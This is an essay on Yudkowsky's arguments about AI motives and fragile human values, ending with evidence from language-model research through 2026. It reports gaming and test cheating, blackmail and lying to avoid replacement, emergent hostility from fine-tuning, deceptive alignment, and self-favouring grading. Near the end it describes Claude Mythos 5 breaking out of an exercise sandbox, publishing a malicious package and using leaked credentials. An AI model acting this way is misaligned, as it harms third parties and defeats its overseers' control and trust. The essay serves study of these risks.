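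Geneticists can roughly measure how alike two living things are by counting the differences in their DNA. Two people differ at roughly one DNA letter in a thousand, and a person and a chimpanzee at about one in a hundred. A person and a program can't be compared this way. Even within biology the count can mislead, since a single changed letter may cause a fatal disease and thousands of others do nothing.

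People with nearly the same brain design can evidently differ greatly in how well they perform a task. Yudkowsky wrote that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. If so, a steadily improving machine should pass through the human range almost at once. In chess this took thirty years, from 1967, when a program called Mac Hack was playing in amateur tournaments, to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

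The map also doesn't show which minds anyone is likely to build. Engineers choose methods they know, test the results on problems people care about, and keep what works, rather than picking at random from every design that would fit into a trillion bits. The machines they make could therefore all come from one small region, and the map doesn't show how near that region is to the human dot.

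## From complex motives to fragile values, 2007 onwards

If complex motives need a cause, machines will not have resentment or pity by default. Yudkowsky knew this in 2001 but wrote mostly about the absence of resentment, which was reassuring. Between 2007 and 2011 he worked out what the absence of pity implied, and concluded that machines would make a worthless future unless they inherited human values in detail.

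The 2001 text already contains hints of this. Yudkowsky's remark that an AI built to value only itself would be selfish like a bacterium implied that even human selfishness, with the instincts that limit it, is complicated. He also considered a sceptic who attacks a one-paragraph definition of Friendliness by imagining an AI that turns the whole solar system into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Yudkowsky replied that the story works only because everyone in the audience can tell that this is unfriendly, a judgement they make with a lot of mental machinery they don't notice. In 2001 he found this hopeful, because an AI that fully understood the machinery might not need a perfect definition. But an AI that had only the paragraph would lack nearly all of what people use to make that judgement.

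### One outcome, a thousand desires

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why natural selection, which spreads whichever genes leave the most copies, didn't produce people who want to leave copies of their genes. An animal that wanted this would eat because it had worked out that starving prevents reproduction, and it would refuse sweets that did its body no good. It would have no interest in sex with contraception. A grandmother of this kind would look after her grandchildren until she cost the family more than she contributed, and then kill herself.

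Nobody is like this. Before the twentieth century nobody even had the concept of inclusive fitness, which counts how many copies of a person's genes the person and their relatives pass on.

Yudkowsky thought an animal could in principle want descendants and have no hunger. It would eat because it knew it had to eat to have descendants, though people sometimes object that it would starve. But evolution couldn't produce such an animal from where it started, because brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal can't foresee that sugar eaten in autumn will become the fat that gets it through winter, so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. But genes can make sugar taste good, so the animal looks for more.

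When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already liked. Adding planning to the existing rewards took far fewer changes than replacing them all with a wish for descendants. The wish would also have been fairly useless at first. Biologists have only worked out in the past century or so why being generous to non-relatives can help an animal leave more descendants, and an animal trying to maximise its descendants without knowing such things would have done badly.

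Tooby and Cosmides called organisms "adaptation-executers", meaning that an animal runs the mechanisms it inherited and doesn't aim at reproduction. A baby who cries in a safe suburb is one, and so is a biologist who uses contraception. Selection for reproduction alone had left people with a taste for sugar, love for their children, curiosity, ambition and a liking for Bach, which Yudkowsky called "a thousand shards of desire". He was glad of this, because he didn't want the galaxies to fill with efficient replicators.

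This holds however many separate instincts people inherit. Even if Byrnes is right that we start with a few social rewards and learn the rest, none of those rewards is for leaving descendants.

### The argument in six steps

Yudkowsky announced the conclusion in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He said it relied on about three quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, and he put off setting out the whole argument. He presented a more compact version at a conference as *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011). Pieced together from these posts and the paper, the argument goes roughly like this:

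1. Natural selection favoured one outcome, the spread of genes, but gave people many separate desires. This is evolutionary psychology.
2. Those desires have no short description. Evolutionary psychology makes this likely, but it also takes a philosophical view about which of people's desires count as their values.
3. A machine won't share the desires unless something puts them there. This is the 2001 premise that complex machinery needs a cause.
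4. A machine with other goals won't switch to ours once it is clever enough to understand them, because it judges any change to itself by the goals it already has. This is a claim about goal systems and would hold for minds that never evolved.
5. Machines far more capable than people will largely decide what the future contains. This is a forecast about technology.
6. A future shaped by nearly all of human values, with one important part missing, could lose nearly all its worth. This is partly a moral judgement and partly a claim about what happens when something very powerful pursues a goal as far as it will go.

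Evolutionary psychology mainly supports the early steps of the argument. Someone could accept everything Tooby and Cosmides wrote and still doubt that one machine will ever control the future, or that a future missing one human value would be so bad.

The claim that human values have no short description depends on what makes something valuable, as LessWrong's article *Complexity of value* concedes. The article uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, friendship, freedom and novelty. It argues that nobody could write the list out in a page of computer code, because it has many items and most of them are hard to define. But a philosopher who thinks only pleasure matters will say that the other items are ways of getting it. Evolution can explain why most people feel that many things matter for their own sake,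 but it can't show that this philosopher is wrong.

Yudkowsky shared many people's first reaction that an alien civilisation with its own values might be fine. He said he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thought that people who hope for this underestimate how much they are asking for. They imagine beings who are conscious, enjoy things and keep discovering new things to enjoy. These are all human preferences about the future, and a machine that only maximises paperclips wouldn't share them.

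Robin Hanson had read all the posts and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that it looks lucky because we judge evolution's results by the values evolution gave us. This explains the apparent luck, but leaves open how many other kinds of mind would also produce something we liked.

### A future without boredom

The best-known example in *Value is Fragile* is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. Yudkowsky thought such a mind would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

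A toy model shows why. Suppose a mind will live for 1,000 days and have one experience a day. A new experience is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and it is worth just as much the hundredth time as the first. The mind tries *n* new experiences and then repeats the best of them until it dies. The best of *n* is worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so the expected total is

50*n* + (1,000 − *n*) × 100*n*/(*n* + 1).

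This is highest when *n* is 44. The mind samples for about six weeks and spends the other 956 days on a single experience. A mind with longer to live should spend a smaller share of its life on new experiences.

| Days available | Days spent on new experiences | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% |
| 1 million | 1,413 | 0.14% |
| 1 trillion | about 1.4 million | 0.00014% |

A person would get tired of the best experience within a week or so and then have a reason to look for another. A mind that doesn't tire of the experience isn't making a mistake by repeating it.

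Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought any efficient machine would get bored anyway. One responded to the 2011 paper by pointing out that such machines show boredom while they have plenty left to explore. Another asked whether that was like saying they feel hunger whenever they need to eat. In the model, the first reader is right about the 44 days and Yudkowsky about the other 956.

The model assumes that new experiences never get better on average. A mind that could keep inventing better ones, or whose surroundings kept changing, would have reason to explore for longer. Variety alone also wouldn't make a future valuable. The output of Bostrom's machine for calculating pi never settles into a repeating pattern, but few people would want a universe full of it.

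*Value is Fragile* gives two more examples. One is a mind that wants the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends but doesn't care whether it has really done so. The other is a mind that makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so there is nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure the second mind was possible.

Earlier the same month, in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he had picked out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would be worst, and added that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved "just these few things". If so, a good future might not need a very detailed copy of human values. These three qualities are complicated, so a machine still wouldn't acquire them by chance, but a much wider range of values would be acceptable than *Value is Fragile* suggests.

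### Machines that like to see people smile

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving machines human values by having them learn from people. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the result into more intelligent machines as an emotion, which Hibbard called love, so that human happiness rewarded the machine and unhappiness punished it.

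In the 2006 draft of his chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of what not to do. After quoting Hibbard, he told a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on their photographs, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny ones. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note that the story may be apocryphal. He then asked whether Hibbard's machine, once powerful enough, would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

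Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, quoted and answered three objections from Hibbard. Hibbard said he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He argued that a superintelligence would be better than people at reading expressions and wouldn't be fooled by molecular pictures. He also said he had since improved the idea. In his 2004 version, the machine would keep learning what human happiness looks like, and the people it currently recognised as human would reward it for getting this right. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. He said reinforcement learning is a general framework that separates an AI's goals from how it achieves them, and that Yudkowsky's own work made the same separation.

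Yudkowsky answered that the problem was general. An early machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiles will far outweigh a programmer's frown. The machine also won't review its own code and return it for correction if the code does the wrong thing, because the machine *is* the code. In *Magical Categories* (2008), he added that a computer can easily tell two pictures apart by checking whether they are identical. Deciding which new pictures belong with the smiles is much harder, because the machine has only its training examples to guide it.

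Hibbard was right that the tank story doesn't cover every way of learning, and that a superintelligence could tell a person from a picture. But being able to tell them apart doesn't give it a reason to prefer the person. People can tell a sweet from a piece of fruit and often choose the sweet. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating sweet things because sweetness was a sign of good food, much as Hibbard wanted to reward machines for smiles because they are a sign of happiness.

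His 2004 version deserved a better answer than Yudkowsky gave it. Yudkowsky said he could see no relevant difference from the original, but people who can keep correcting a machine may catch mistakes that its first teachers missed. The weakness is that the machine can influence the people who correct it. Drugging them might be easier than helping them, and people on the right drugs would probably agree that they were happy.

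### Buy low, sell high

When part of Yudkowsky's chapter reappeared in a 2012 book, the philosopher Colin Allen contributed a short response. Allen accepted the advice to choose the right goal for an AI and not to trust the AI outside the conditions in which engineers had tested it. But he thought this advice was about as useful as a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high". He had first heard the tank story more than 25 years earlier. He also complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing from after 2004, although other researchers had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines.

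Allen's main point was that engineers start with something they already have, then test and refine it, so the risks depend on the route they take. A superhuman AI developed from self-driving cars might go wrong in different ways from one developed from military robots, and Yudkowsky had skipped straight to the superhuman stage.

This criticism has held up well. The fragility argument describes what happens if a machine lacks some human values, but which values it lacks depends on how people build it. In 2012 few people expected the most capable machines to start out by learning to predict human writing.

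Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman had a more basic complaint in The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* (2011). They imagined a child asking a robot babysitter for ice cream. The robot has to weigh the child's wishes, the sugar and fat, and the risks of eating too little fat. Perhaps the child is also very sad and nothing else will cheer him up. In a harder case, an armed robot sees a man about to shoot someone and can stop him only by shooting him first. Better predictions won't settle what the robot should do, because people disagree about how much each outcome matters. Keiper and Schulman thought that Friendly AI theorists had ignored this problem.

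Keiper and Schulman were attacking one of Yudkowsky's early definitions, under which a machine would do what people asked without causing involuntary pain or death. They were right that no such formula is adequate, and by 2009 Yudkowsky was saying so himself. They also argued that a being without longings much like ours could never sympathise with us or be our friend. This is close to the fragility argument, but they concluded that the whole project was misguided, while Yudkowsky thought it was difficult and urgent.

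### Human values as a single target

Keiper and Schulman's gunman example raises the question of whose values a machine should have. Yudkowsky's answer relied on the psychological unity of humankind, an idea he had first used to explain why people expect human motives in machines. If all people share the same complex psychological machinery, "human values" can mean a single set of values that a machine could get right or wrong.

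In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want everyone on the right, and the Sinisters want everyone on the left. Both groups really want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller can satisfy them both by finding out which side is safer. Yudkowsky hoped that many human disagreements would turn out this way. In 2004 he proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed.

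Psychological unity is weaker support for giving a very powerful machine a single target than it was for the point about anthropomorphism. You can guess how a stranger will take an insult even if the two of you are only roughly alike, but a single target requires people's values to agree closely once they have thought things through. Evidence that everyone feels anger and joy doesn't show that their values would agree that closely.

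*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and reports that most of them never define "values". They use people's preferences instead, which can reduce a complicated ideal to a choice between two options.

### Human paperclippers

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why, if small differences in values ruin the future, the differences between people wouldn't ruin it too. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe of perfect experiences that never changed, or with experiences that had nothing to do with reality. Yudkowsky used both as examples of worthless futures, and by that standard these friends' values are no better than those of machines that want paperclips.

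Carlsmith thought the best general argument for fragility was that two goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary cases but different ones in extreme cases. He borrowed an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train you take between those stations. But if you stay on to the end, the red line takes you to Richmond and the green line takes you to Warm Springs, on the other side of the map. Similarly, giving to charity is good under almost every moral theory, but taken to extremes, one theory leads to a universe full of rats on heroin and another to giant cubes of semiprecious stone in which people sing hymns for ever.

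The argument applies to people as well as machines. If two people agreed that only pleasure matters but had slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, each would find the other's ideal universe worthless. Carlsmith extended the reasoning to a single person whose values change slightly after reading a book or falling in love. The only safe ruler of the universe would then be you, with exactly the values you have now.

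Carlsmith didn't believe this, and he noted that Yudkowsky didn't either. Carlsmith thought a great many people, if put in charge, would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But anyone who expects a bad future from machines and not from humans has to explain the difference. One explanation is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith called this a convenient hypothesis that nobody had properly defended.

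This is a serious problem for using psychological unity in both places. The genetic argument allows people to differ in the settings of a shared design, and those differences may be exactly what matters once someone pursues a value to its limit. Either the settings don't matter much, and values are less fragile than Yudkowsky said, or they do, and "human values" isn't a single target.

Carlsmith suggested thinking less about whose values are right and more about the balance of power. People have never agreed on everything, and they live together partly because nobody is strong enough to impose their ideal universe on everyone else. This didn't reassure him much about AI, because machines might become so powerful that humans would have nothing to bargain with. Even without a dictator, a world of many AIs that wanted things like staples or drawing pins might have no room for people.

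One reader thought even this conceded too much. If adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, the reader argued, then population growth would too, since other people's values also differ from ours. But hardly anyone thinks they would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This is a good reply to the general claim, but people need one another in a way that machines may not need us.

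### Leaving something out and getting it slightly wrong

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, accepted that people differ but drew a more hopeful conclusion. Grace (2022) argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that human values are a region rather than a point. Even one person might end up with different values depending on how their thinking went. Letting an AI with values inside that region decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other human decide it. The open question is therefore how close an AI's values need to be to human values.

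Grace also thought Yudkowsky had chosen the wrong kind of example. He had removed boredom completely, which shows that values don't survive the loss of a whole part but is little evidence about small errors. By the same argument, human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks terrible. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a neural network trained on photographs almost never does, although Grace had once seen one produce a face made of green goo. She suspected that people would make mistakes like forgetting boredom if they wrote down human values from memory, which seemed closer to the plan in 2009.

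Suppose a future's worth is the amount of happiness in it multiplied by the amount of novelty, and a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between them. An even split gives the maximum, 50 × 50, or 2,500. A machine that gives happiness somewhat too much weight will divide the resources unevenly.

| Units spent on happiness | Units spent on novelty | Worth of the future, as a share of the best possible |
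|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 60 | 40 | 96% |
| 90 | 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

Grace is right about the second row, and Yudkowsky is right about the last. The result also depends on multiplying happiness by novelty. If worth were their sum, every row would have the same score, and leaving out novelty would not reduce the total worth.

But a machine can give both things equal weight and still be wrong about what they are. Suppose it devotes 50 units to novelty, and its idea of novelty includes random static on a screen. If static takes fewer resources to make than art, the machine will make static and produce no real novelty. This is Hibbard's problem again, and it weakens the comparison with faces. A program that generates typical faces isn't searching for the most face-like picture. When researchers have searched for the image that a recognition network scores highest, they have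 often got something no person would recognise.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, also argued that the gap between an AI's values and ours could be larger than she allowed. Grace made one large exception: training might produce an AI that understands its situation and pretends to share our values until it is free to act on its own values. Its own values could be almost anything, so there would be no reason to expect them to be close to ours.

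### Understanding and caring

Early discussions of fragile values often featured machines that misunderstood what people wanted. In one of Yudkowsky's stories from 2007, a man whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and a device grants the wish literally by throwing her out. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps fetching water until the room floods.

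GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, didn't behave like this. It usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues should therefore admit that part of the problem was easier than they had expected. As he read them, they had expected two difficulties: writing down a function that judged outcomes about as well as a person does, and getting an AI to care about it. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good, but he didn't claim that it cared about the answer.

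Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The complexity of human values mattered to him because someone has to get all of it into the machine's preferences, and a good description of it elsewhere in the machine isn't enough. Another critic of Barnett's said that a program could also call a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and that nobody thinks this solves the problem. A reader answered that a person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model can be part of the machine that makes the decision.

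Barnett had a point about timing. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to understand language so well so early. The timing matters because developers can use an ability that arrives before superintelligence, but may have no chance to use it if both arrive together.

The strongest support for Yudkowsky's distinction comes from human evolution. His institute pointed out in 2017 that people who learn what sex is "for" don't start to find contraceptives abhorrent. They understand the process that made them without wanting to serve it, and a machine could understand its makers equally well without wanting to serve them.

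But the comparison is weak in one respect. When our reward systems evolved, no brain had a concept of reproductive fitness that a reward could be attached to. AI developers are in a better position because they can start with a network that already has a concept of kindness, and then train it to act kindly. The hard part is getting the network to care about kindness itself, rather than something that usually goes with it.

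It also isn't obvious what caring would mean for a language model. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them. Another, Vojta Kovarik, was willing to say that current models do care, but he worried about whether they would still care when they became powerful, met unfamiliar situations or pursued a goal much harder. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could make models that users couldn't trick into ignoring their rules, without relying on separate filters. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, allowed that GPT-4 might be faking its good behaviour, but found it more plausible that it had learned to behave well much as a person does.

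The models of late 2026 understand people better than GPT-4 did, so Barnett's claim about understanding looks stronger than when he made it. They also carry out long tasks with little supervision, so developers can judge them by what they do as well as by their answers to moral questions. The argument about caring is harder to settle by observing behavior because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001, an AI with the wrong goals has good reason to behave well until it no longer needs to.

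A machine that did care might also reason its way out of caring. Some philosophers argue that we shouldn't trust our moral beliefs, because evolution shaped them to help our ancestors reproduce, not to be true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that these arguments imply that we should change our values drastically, and that an AI that accepted the arguments might abandon the values it had learned from us. Thinking about the same evolutionary history had made Yudkowsky less ashamed of values that seemed merely human, but he already held those values when he began.

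## Machines trained on human writing, 2020 onwards

The leading AI companies trained networks on enormous amounts of human writing rather than designing a mind part by part as Yudkowsky had pictured in 2001. The method attracted wide attention in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any passage of English plausibly.

### From predicting text to answering questions

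A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of its training, called pre-training, a program shows the model part of a text, and the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then calculates a penalty, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text.

Suppose the text says "Sam punched Joe on the nose, so Joe punched him", and the model has to predict the word after "so Joe". If it gives "punched" a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6. If it gives 60%, the penalty is 0.5. The training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, then does the same for trillions of other words. Learning anything that makes human writing more predictable reduces the penalty, including grammar, arithmetic and the fact that people hit back.

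In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compare the resulting model to an author who has to understand a large cast of characters. Suppose that in a story, a former colleague asks a man for a reference for a job the man secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants.

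In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant. They format text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's side. They reinforce helpful and accurate answers and discourage harmful ones. They also train the model on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as fixing a program. Marks and colleagues regard the assistant as one more character, and argue that post-training mostly determines what sort of character it is.

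### The cause that was missing in 2001

Pre-training could give a machine a human drive without either of the causes Yudkowsky had allowed for, a programmer's decision or a history of selection like ours. People have an instinct for revenge and have written millions of accounts of taking it. A model that predicts these accounts well has learned when people take offence, whom they blame and how hard they hit back. The drive had seemed too intricate to arise in software by accident because it has these parts, but a company can now train them into a machine without anyone there thinking about revenge.

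Yudkowsky came close to considering this. He expected a young AI to have met thousands or even millions of hints on the Internet that humans hit back. But he treated the hints as facts the AI could use when deciding what to do, not as something that would shape the AI itself. In one footnote, though, he allowed that a rather stupid AI might "rapidly retrieve the 'punch back' answer from memories of human literature". He thought an AI that copied people so blindly would be dangerous, because it might just as easily try to strangle the attacker, or "burst into tears" and complain that the attacker didn't love it any more.

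The footnote describes language models fairly well, except that they aren't stupid. Marks and colleagues report that Google's Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress when they can't solve a programming problem, and that one Gemini model made worse decisions when it expressed panic while playing *Pokémon*. There is no obvious reason to train a model to behave this way.

A model can write about revenge without wanting it, much as it can understand kindness without caring about it, so finding a possible cause of such motives doesn't refute the predictions of 2001. Testing those predictions requires evidence of what models do and what happens inside them. Most of the evidence about their internal workings comes from the companies that develop them, which have full access to their own models.

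### Anger without adrenaline

Yudkowsky predicted that if someone hit a young AI, its attention would shift and nothing else would happen automatically. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word. They recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This left a pattern of activity characteristic of each emotion, such as desperation.

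The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says a dose of Tylenol has taken all their pain away and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which could kill, the pattern for terror became stronger, although the user still sounded delighted.

The researchers then added the patterns to the network's activity while it worked on seven programming tasks. No honest solution could pass the tests, so the model had to admit failure or cheat. Weakening the desperation pattern reduced the rate of cheating to about 5%, and strengthening it by the same amount raised the rate to about 70%. The calm pattern had the opposite effect. In one case where the model cheated under added desperation, nothing in its written reasoning sounded desperate, so the pattern affects more than the tone of the writing.

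In another experiment, Claude played an email assistant at a company and discovered that the executive about to wipe it was having an affair. When the researchers added a little anger, Claude became more likely to blackmail him. When they added a lot, it told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to retaliate only when doing so served its goals, but here one retaliated at their expense. Because the researchers supplied the anger, the experiment shows that Claude has something that works like a human temper, but not that it often loses it. In transcripts from its ordinary training, the anger pattern appeared when Claude was refusing to help design features that would exploit children.

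The patterns seem to come mainly from pre-training. The researchers gave the model a range of prompts before and after post-training, and measured the patterns just before each reply. The two sets of measurements correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made the model gloomier, more reflective, less playful and less spiteful, but it mostly adjusted patterns that were already there. This is good evidence that human writing can be the kind of cause Yudkowsky thought was missing.

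Human writing supplied something that is not quite human emotion. A model has no heart rate or hormones. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the patterns in Claude follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting mood that the model carried through a conversation and didn't find one, though their methods could have missed it. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

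### Learning to be the villain

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant adding security holes to people's programs without telling them. They then asked it about subjects other than programming. On eight questions they had selected, the model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Its answers included the claim that AIs should enslave humans, although nothing in the training examples was about humans, AIs or slavery.

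Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would sabotage a stranger's program. An honest and competent assistant wouldn't, so each example is evidence that the assistant is a different kind of character. A toy calculation shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose the model initially assigns a 98% probability to the assistant being helpful, 1% to its being malicious and 1% to its being careless. A helpful assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, a malicious one 50% and a careless one 30%.

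| Insecure examples seen | Helpful | Malicious | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| 2 | 3% | 71% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 82% | 18% |

If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters will write it, so the examples are no longer evidence for one over another. When researchers add such a request to the examples used to train real models, the code is as bad as before, but the models don't become generally hostile. Marks and colleagues compare this to children, who may learn to bully if adults praise them for bullying, but not for playing a bully in a school play.

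The toy model predicts practically no chance of a helpful assistant after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o still answered most of the questions normally. Training evidently teaches some narrow habits as well as a character. Evidence from inside the network also supports the idea of a character. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern in GPT-4o that controlled much of the hostile behaviour and was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage.

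In 2001, Yudkowsky mocked the film cliché of the good AI that turns evil and instantly acquires every unpleasant human emotion. GPT-4o did something somewhat similar. Yudkowsky had reasoned that nothing in a machine would link one vice to another, but vices are linked in human writing, which includes the films he mocked. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model went on to explain that the goal was to make paperclips, the stock example of a bad goal in writing about AI, including Yudkowsky's. Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that anything in the model's post-training encouraged this.

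In 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested how writing about AI influences models by changing the models' training text. Adding documents about AIs behaving badly made the resulting assistants behave worse, while adding documents about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of bad choices in their tests from 45% to 9%. This is stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between a model's behavior and a film, because the researchers changed the text themselves.

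Yudkowsky called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists", but Marks and colleagues recommend it, at least for the assistant character. They think an assistant that saw itself as a mistreated worker might come to resent its developers and sabotage them, because such a character would do so in a story. In 2001, an AI turning on its makers out of resentment was the standard example of a silly idea about AI.

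### The welfare of what?

In Yudkowsky's account, a young Friendly AI asked about its own welfare would reply, "The welfare of what?" Current models do answer questions about their own welfare. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would one day stop running it. It answered that if it had anything like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". Before post-training, the same model had said that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. Models also sometimes speak as if they were human. Asked why people crave sugar, Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

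"The welfare of what?" was therefore wrong as a prediction about what machines would say, but it may have been closer to the truth about how they work. For a human, fearing for oneself is very different from knowing that somebody else is afraid. But Sofroniew and colleagues found the same emotion patterns active in Claude whether the emotion belonged to the assistant, the user or a person in a story. The assistant's feelings seemed to have no privileged place, which resembles Yudkowsky's description of a mind in which no point is marked as the centre. The researchers couldn't rule out, though, that they had missed separate patterns for the assistant.

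In staged tests, models from several companies have sometimes lied or used blackmail to avoid being replaced. This could reflect a fear of death copied from human writing, or just that staying in operation was useful for whatever they were trying to do.

### Marking their own homework

Yudkowsky also predicted that a machine's beliefs would be no more likely to favour the machine than to favour anything else. Researchers have had many chances to test this, because developers often use language models to grade the work of language models.

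In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had language models compare summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries to others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more, and training a model to recognise its writing increased the bias. The cause may be familiarity rather than vanity. Koki Wataoka and colleagues found in the same year that models give high marks to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it, and a model can easily predict its own text.

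A model could also prefer its own work because it is better. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers, including mathematics and programming problems. Models that were good at answering were also good at judging, so much of their preference for their own answers was justified. But when a strong model had answered wrongly, it was especially prone to prefer its own wrong answer. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this tendency.

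The research group Epoch AI has since found the bias in more realistic work. It tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met those standards, and that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

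These results count against the tadpole, but they are weaker evidence for anything like human self-regard, which concerns the person and not just a style of writing. A test could separate the two by asking a model to rate somebody else's work labelled as its own, along with its own work rewritten in an unfamiliar style. Ratings that followed the label would suggest something like vanity, while ratings that followed the style would suggest a preference for familiar writing.

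### Breaking in without a grudge

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where Claude models broke into real computer systems. In each case the model was doing an exercise that required finding a secret piece of information on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

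In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

As far as Anthropic could tell, none of this involved a grudge. The models kept to the exercise, didn't try to hide what they had done or work with other copies of themselves, and in some cases tried to stop. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious. These findings support Yudkowsky's view that resentful rebellion was the wrong thing to worry about. A separate incident, which the September assessment didn't cover, is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff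 had deliberately given it internet access.

The closest example in *Creating Friendly AI* to Mythos 5's behavior is a traffic controller that runs over pedestrians because it has never considered that this is bad. But the possibility of harm had occurred to Mythos 5. Several times, when it found signs that the internet was real, it remarked that its next step would work whether or not it was.

The model kept saying that everything was a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements largely at face value, and described the incidents in July as closer to operational failures. It later re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the record, adding clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model conceded that it might be doing harm, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise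 a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

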